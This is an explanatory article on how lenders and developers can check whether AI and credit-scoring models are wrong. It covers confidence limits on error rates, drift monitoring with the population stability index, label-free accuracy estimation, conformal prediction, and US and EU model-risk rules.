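Under the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ random cases without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a model makes no confident mistakes in 3,000 random messages, the limit is about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 such mistakes in a million messages. A single mistake in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

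The limit applies only to the population the bank sampled, so it doesn't cover another bank's customers, or this bank's customers after it launches a new product. If 2% of the messages are in Polish, the sample contains about 60 of them, and the limit for Polish messages alone is about 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the bank chose the number of cases in advance and ran the test once. A developer whose model errs at a rate of exactly 0.1% could instead restart the count after every mistake until the model gets 3,000 answers in a row right. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so after 14 attempts the developer is more likely than not to have an error-free run to show customers.

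Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a limit on the probability that the next case will show a *kind* of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit stays valid however the tester decides when to stop. Estimating this probability is a version of the missing-mass problem, which Turing's method addresses for a sample of fixed size by counting the items seen only once. On records of coding agents at work, their method gave tighter limits than a standard estimate corrected for checking the results repeatedly. It requires a tester who can recognise a failure and tell whether it is of a new kind, which is much easier when an agent deletes a database than when a model gives a wrong credit score.

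### Why scores take longer to check than text

Anyone who doubts a fabricated legal citation can look it up immediately and find that the case doesn't exist. To test a predicted 20% chance of default, a lender has to count defaults among many similar borrowers, because a single default doesn't refute the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts that 5% of a group will default, and the true rate has risen to 6%. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation for the number of loans is

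$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.84\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94}}{0.06 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}900 .$$

A lender that makes 500 such loans a month needs about eight months to make 3,900. If the model predicts default within two years, the last of these loans reaches its outcome about 32 months after the lender made the first. To run the same check on a group that makes up a tenth of its borrowers, the lender needs 39,000 loans in total. A larger error, such as a rise from 5% to 10%, would show up in only about 185 loans, though these also need time to reach an outcome.

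The lender could count early missed payments instead of defaults. This would give results sooner, but it would test a different prediction. Missed payments can also disappear from credit files while borrowers are still in trouble, as happened under forbearance during the pandemic.

Models can become less accurate as they age. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) examined four standard types of model on 32 datasets, training each model on one year of data and testing it at randomly chosen later dates. Errors grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then began to fail abruptly, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate.

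The datasets contained no abrupt changes in the outcome, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Gradual concept shift could still have occurred, and may explain much of the ageing. The 91% is good evidence that a model's initial test results go out of date. It is poor evidence of how fast a credit model ages, because none of the data concerned loans and 11 of the 32 datasets were share prices, which can move outside the range of the training data within months.

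### Monitoring the inputs

Outcomes arrive late, but a lender sees its applications immediately. Most monitoring therefore compares current inputs with those in the training data. The best-known measure in lending is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into groups and calculates

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_j (a_j - b_j)\,\ln\frac{a_j}{b_j} ,$$

where $b_j$ is the share of applicants in group $j$ in the training data and $a_j$ is the share now. Suppose 40% of past applicants had low debt ratios, 40% medium and 20% high. If the shares are now 20%, 40% and 40%, the low and high groups each contribute 0.14, and the PSI is 0.28.

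Under the usual convention, described in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. These cut-offs are crude because, according to the review, the proper critical value depends on the sample size and the number of groups. The review also notes that the index becomes infinite if a group appears in only one of the two populations.

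A high PSI also doesn't by itself show that the model has got worse, as *CredWise* (2026) points out. The paper compared loans from 2007–2016 with later ones. The PSI for credit utilisation, the share of their credit limits that borrowers were using, rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, while the PSI for income stayed at 0.01 or below.

Statistical tests can replace the fixed cut-offs. Rabanser and colleagues compared several tests on two collections of images that they had altered in known ways. The best approach checked, for each class, whether the classifier's output probabilities were distributed differently on new images than on familiar ones. With 100 new images, it detected large changes 82% of the time and small ones 14% of the time. With 10,000, it detected every large change and 54% of the small ones. When some or all images of one class were removed, a form of label shift, it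 detected the change only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

The tests also flagged harmless changes. They detected when objects had been photographed from the opposite side, although the classifier still recognised them. They also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently. Rabanser and colleagues suggest separating harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling the most unusual new cases and checking the model's answers against those labels. Labelling images takes a few minutes, but a lender can't label a loan until the borrower repays it or defaults.

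A concept shift can leave every input statistic unchanged:

| Year | 500 tenants | 500 homeowners | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% default | 8% default | 2% and 8% |
| 2026 | 8% default | 2% default | 2% and 8% |

The PSI is zero for every input and for the scores, and the overall default rate is still 5%. But the model now ranks the two groups in the wrong order, and nothing calculated from the applications and scores could reveal it.

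Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran this experiment on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans had no effect on any of four monitors. None of the monitors uses outcomes, so this result had to happen. It confirms the logic but doesn't show how common such shifts are.

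The study's other result is more troubling in practice. With a model trained on loans from 2008, all four monitors exceeded their alarm limits every year from 2012 on. When Solozobov then added errors to the inputs, some of the underlying figures rose further, but the combined alert was already at its maximum. Regular retraining would reduce this problem.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes. One detector that uses only the inputs ranked best on every dataset when the input columns were abruptly scrambled, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when one class took on another's label. The most consistent detectors tracked the model's errors, which requires knowing the correct labels. The experiment supplied each label right after the prediction,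 but a lender could use these detectors only on loans old enough to have an outcome.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

More ambitious methods estimate how accurate a model is on new cases before anyone knows the outcomes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple one called average thresholded confidence. If a model is right on 90% of held-out familiar cases, the analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 80% of new cases exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

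On most of the image and text datasets tested, the better version of this method was off by less than 5 percentage points on average, without using any new labels. When the new images showed unfamiliar types of a known class, such as an animal breed absent from the training data, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset. Other methods did worse. In the example of tenants and homeowners above, the scores don't change, so the method would report the old accuracy.

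Garg and colleagues also prove that every method of this kind has the same limitation. Even an analyst who knows the complete relation between inputs and outcomes in the old data, and the exact distribution of the new inputs, may be unable to determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data. Without further assumptions, the analyst can do so for an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge leaves one possible relation between the new inputs and their outcomes. If two relations are possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and the available data fit both.

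Two ordinary assumptions are enough to cause problems. Suppose 20% of a lender's past applicants had a high debt ratio, and 20% of that group defaulted, compared with 5% of the others. The overall default rate was 8%. Suppose also that the share of applicants with a high ratio has since risen to 25%.

- Under covariate shift, the risk at each ratio stays the same, so the new default rate is $0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 5\% = 8.75\%$.
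- Under label shift, defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. Half of the past defaulters had a high ratio, and so did 17.4% of the repayers. To bring the share of high ratios up to 25%, the default rate must have risen to 23%.

The applications are the same in both cases, but one is a small change in business and the other might bankrupt the lender. To get an answer, researchers have to assume some kind of stability. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) lists covariate shift, label shift and sparse joint shift as options. In sparse joint shift, the outcome and a few inputs change while the other inputs keep their relation to them. The choice is awkward for lenders because, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports, concept shifts are common in tabular data, often when nobody collected a relevant variable.

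A wrong assumption can be worse than no estimate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a failed database operation has replaced their activity with zeros, which has no effect on whether they leave.

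The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score in two ways. Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble current ones, so it assumes the customers have changed. Optimal transport, as used here, matches current records to past ones and keeps the past outcomes, which suits a recording fault. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming the old F1 still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
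|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, ignoring the shift would have given the most accurate estimate. Leest and colleagues recommend logging faults in the data pipeline and reproducing them on old data with known outcomes, which generally improved the estimates. This helps with errors in how data is recorded, since an engineer can observe those directly, but an engineer can't learn from a log that homeowners have become riskier.

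*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm during harmful shifts but not harmless ones. D3M samples many slightly different versions of a model's last layer. It measures how often the most divergent version disagrees with the model on familiar data, and raises an alarm if disagreement on new data is unusually high. The paper proves that D3M works as intended, but only under certain assumptions about the shift. D3M would also miss the case of the tenants and homeowners, because identical inputs produce the same disagreement.

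Even the old data lack outcomes for refused applicants, a problem called selective labels. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for both this and covariate shift. On hospital records, their method estimated a model's error more accurately than methods that correct for only one. The correction assumes that past decisions depended on recorded information, so it would fail for a lender whose loan officers turned people away on a hunch.

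### Sets of answers instead of single ones

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a bank has 99 messages whose correct categories it knows. For each message, an analyst subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct category from 1, so a larger result means the model did worse. The 90th smallest of the 99 results is 0.85, so for each new message the system returns every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

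If a new message comes from the same source as the 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order (ignoring ties). So it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right category. This guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated. A poor model produces longer sets, which show uncertainty that an ordinary label doesn't.

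However, the 90% is an average, so a system can meet it and still fail on the cases that matter. If 5% of borrowers default, a system that always returns "will repay" is right for 95% of borrowers, which meets a 90% guarantee, but it misses every defaulter. The lender can avoid this by calibrating separately on past defaulters and past repayers, if it has data on enough defaulters.

Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when new cases come from a different source. Solozobov cites a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm for harmful shifts, but also cites work on "conformal blindness", where a monitor fails to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes because the distribution it observes stays the same.

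### Rules for banks in the US and the EU

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to an ordinary credit model but not to a chatbot. A model like Jev would be a borderline case.

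Several of its recommendations match the tests above. Developers may test a model on data from a later period, and validators compare its outputs with real outcomes. Banks monitor whether the model still performs as expected. They also validate products bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret, so a slogan on a vendor's website would not be enough. But the guidance sets no required measure or threshold, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models.

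The EU's AI Act, which is binding, treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers must test such a system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions, and collect data on its performance throughout its life. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people, which is close to the calibration test by group. These duties don't apply to credit scoring yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

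Solozobov observes that neither the AI Act nor the old US guidance specifies how to monitor a model whose outcomes are not yet known. The new US text says only that a bank's approach to comparing outputs with outcomes depends partly on "data availability". Neither set of rules specifically requires a lender to report accuracy at each level of abstention or an upper limit on confident errors. A bank could follow both and still not know whether its credit model gives any sign when it is wrong.
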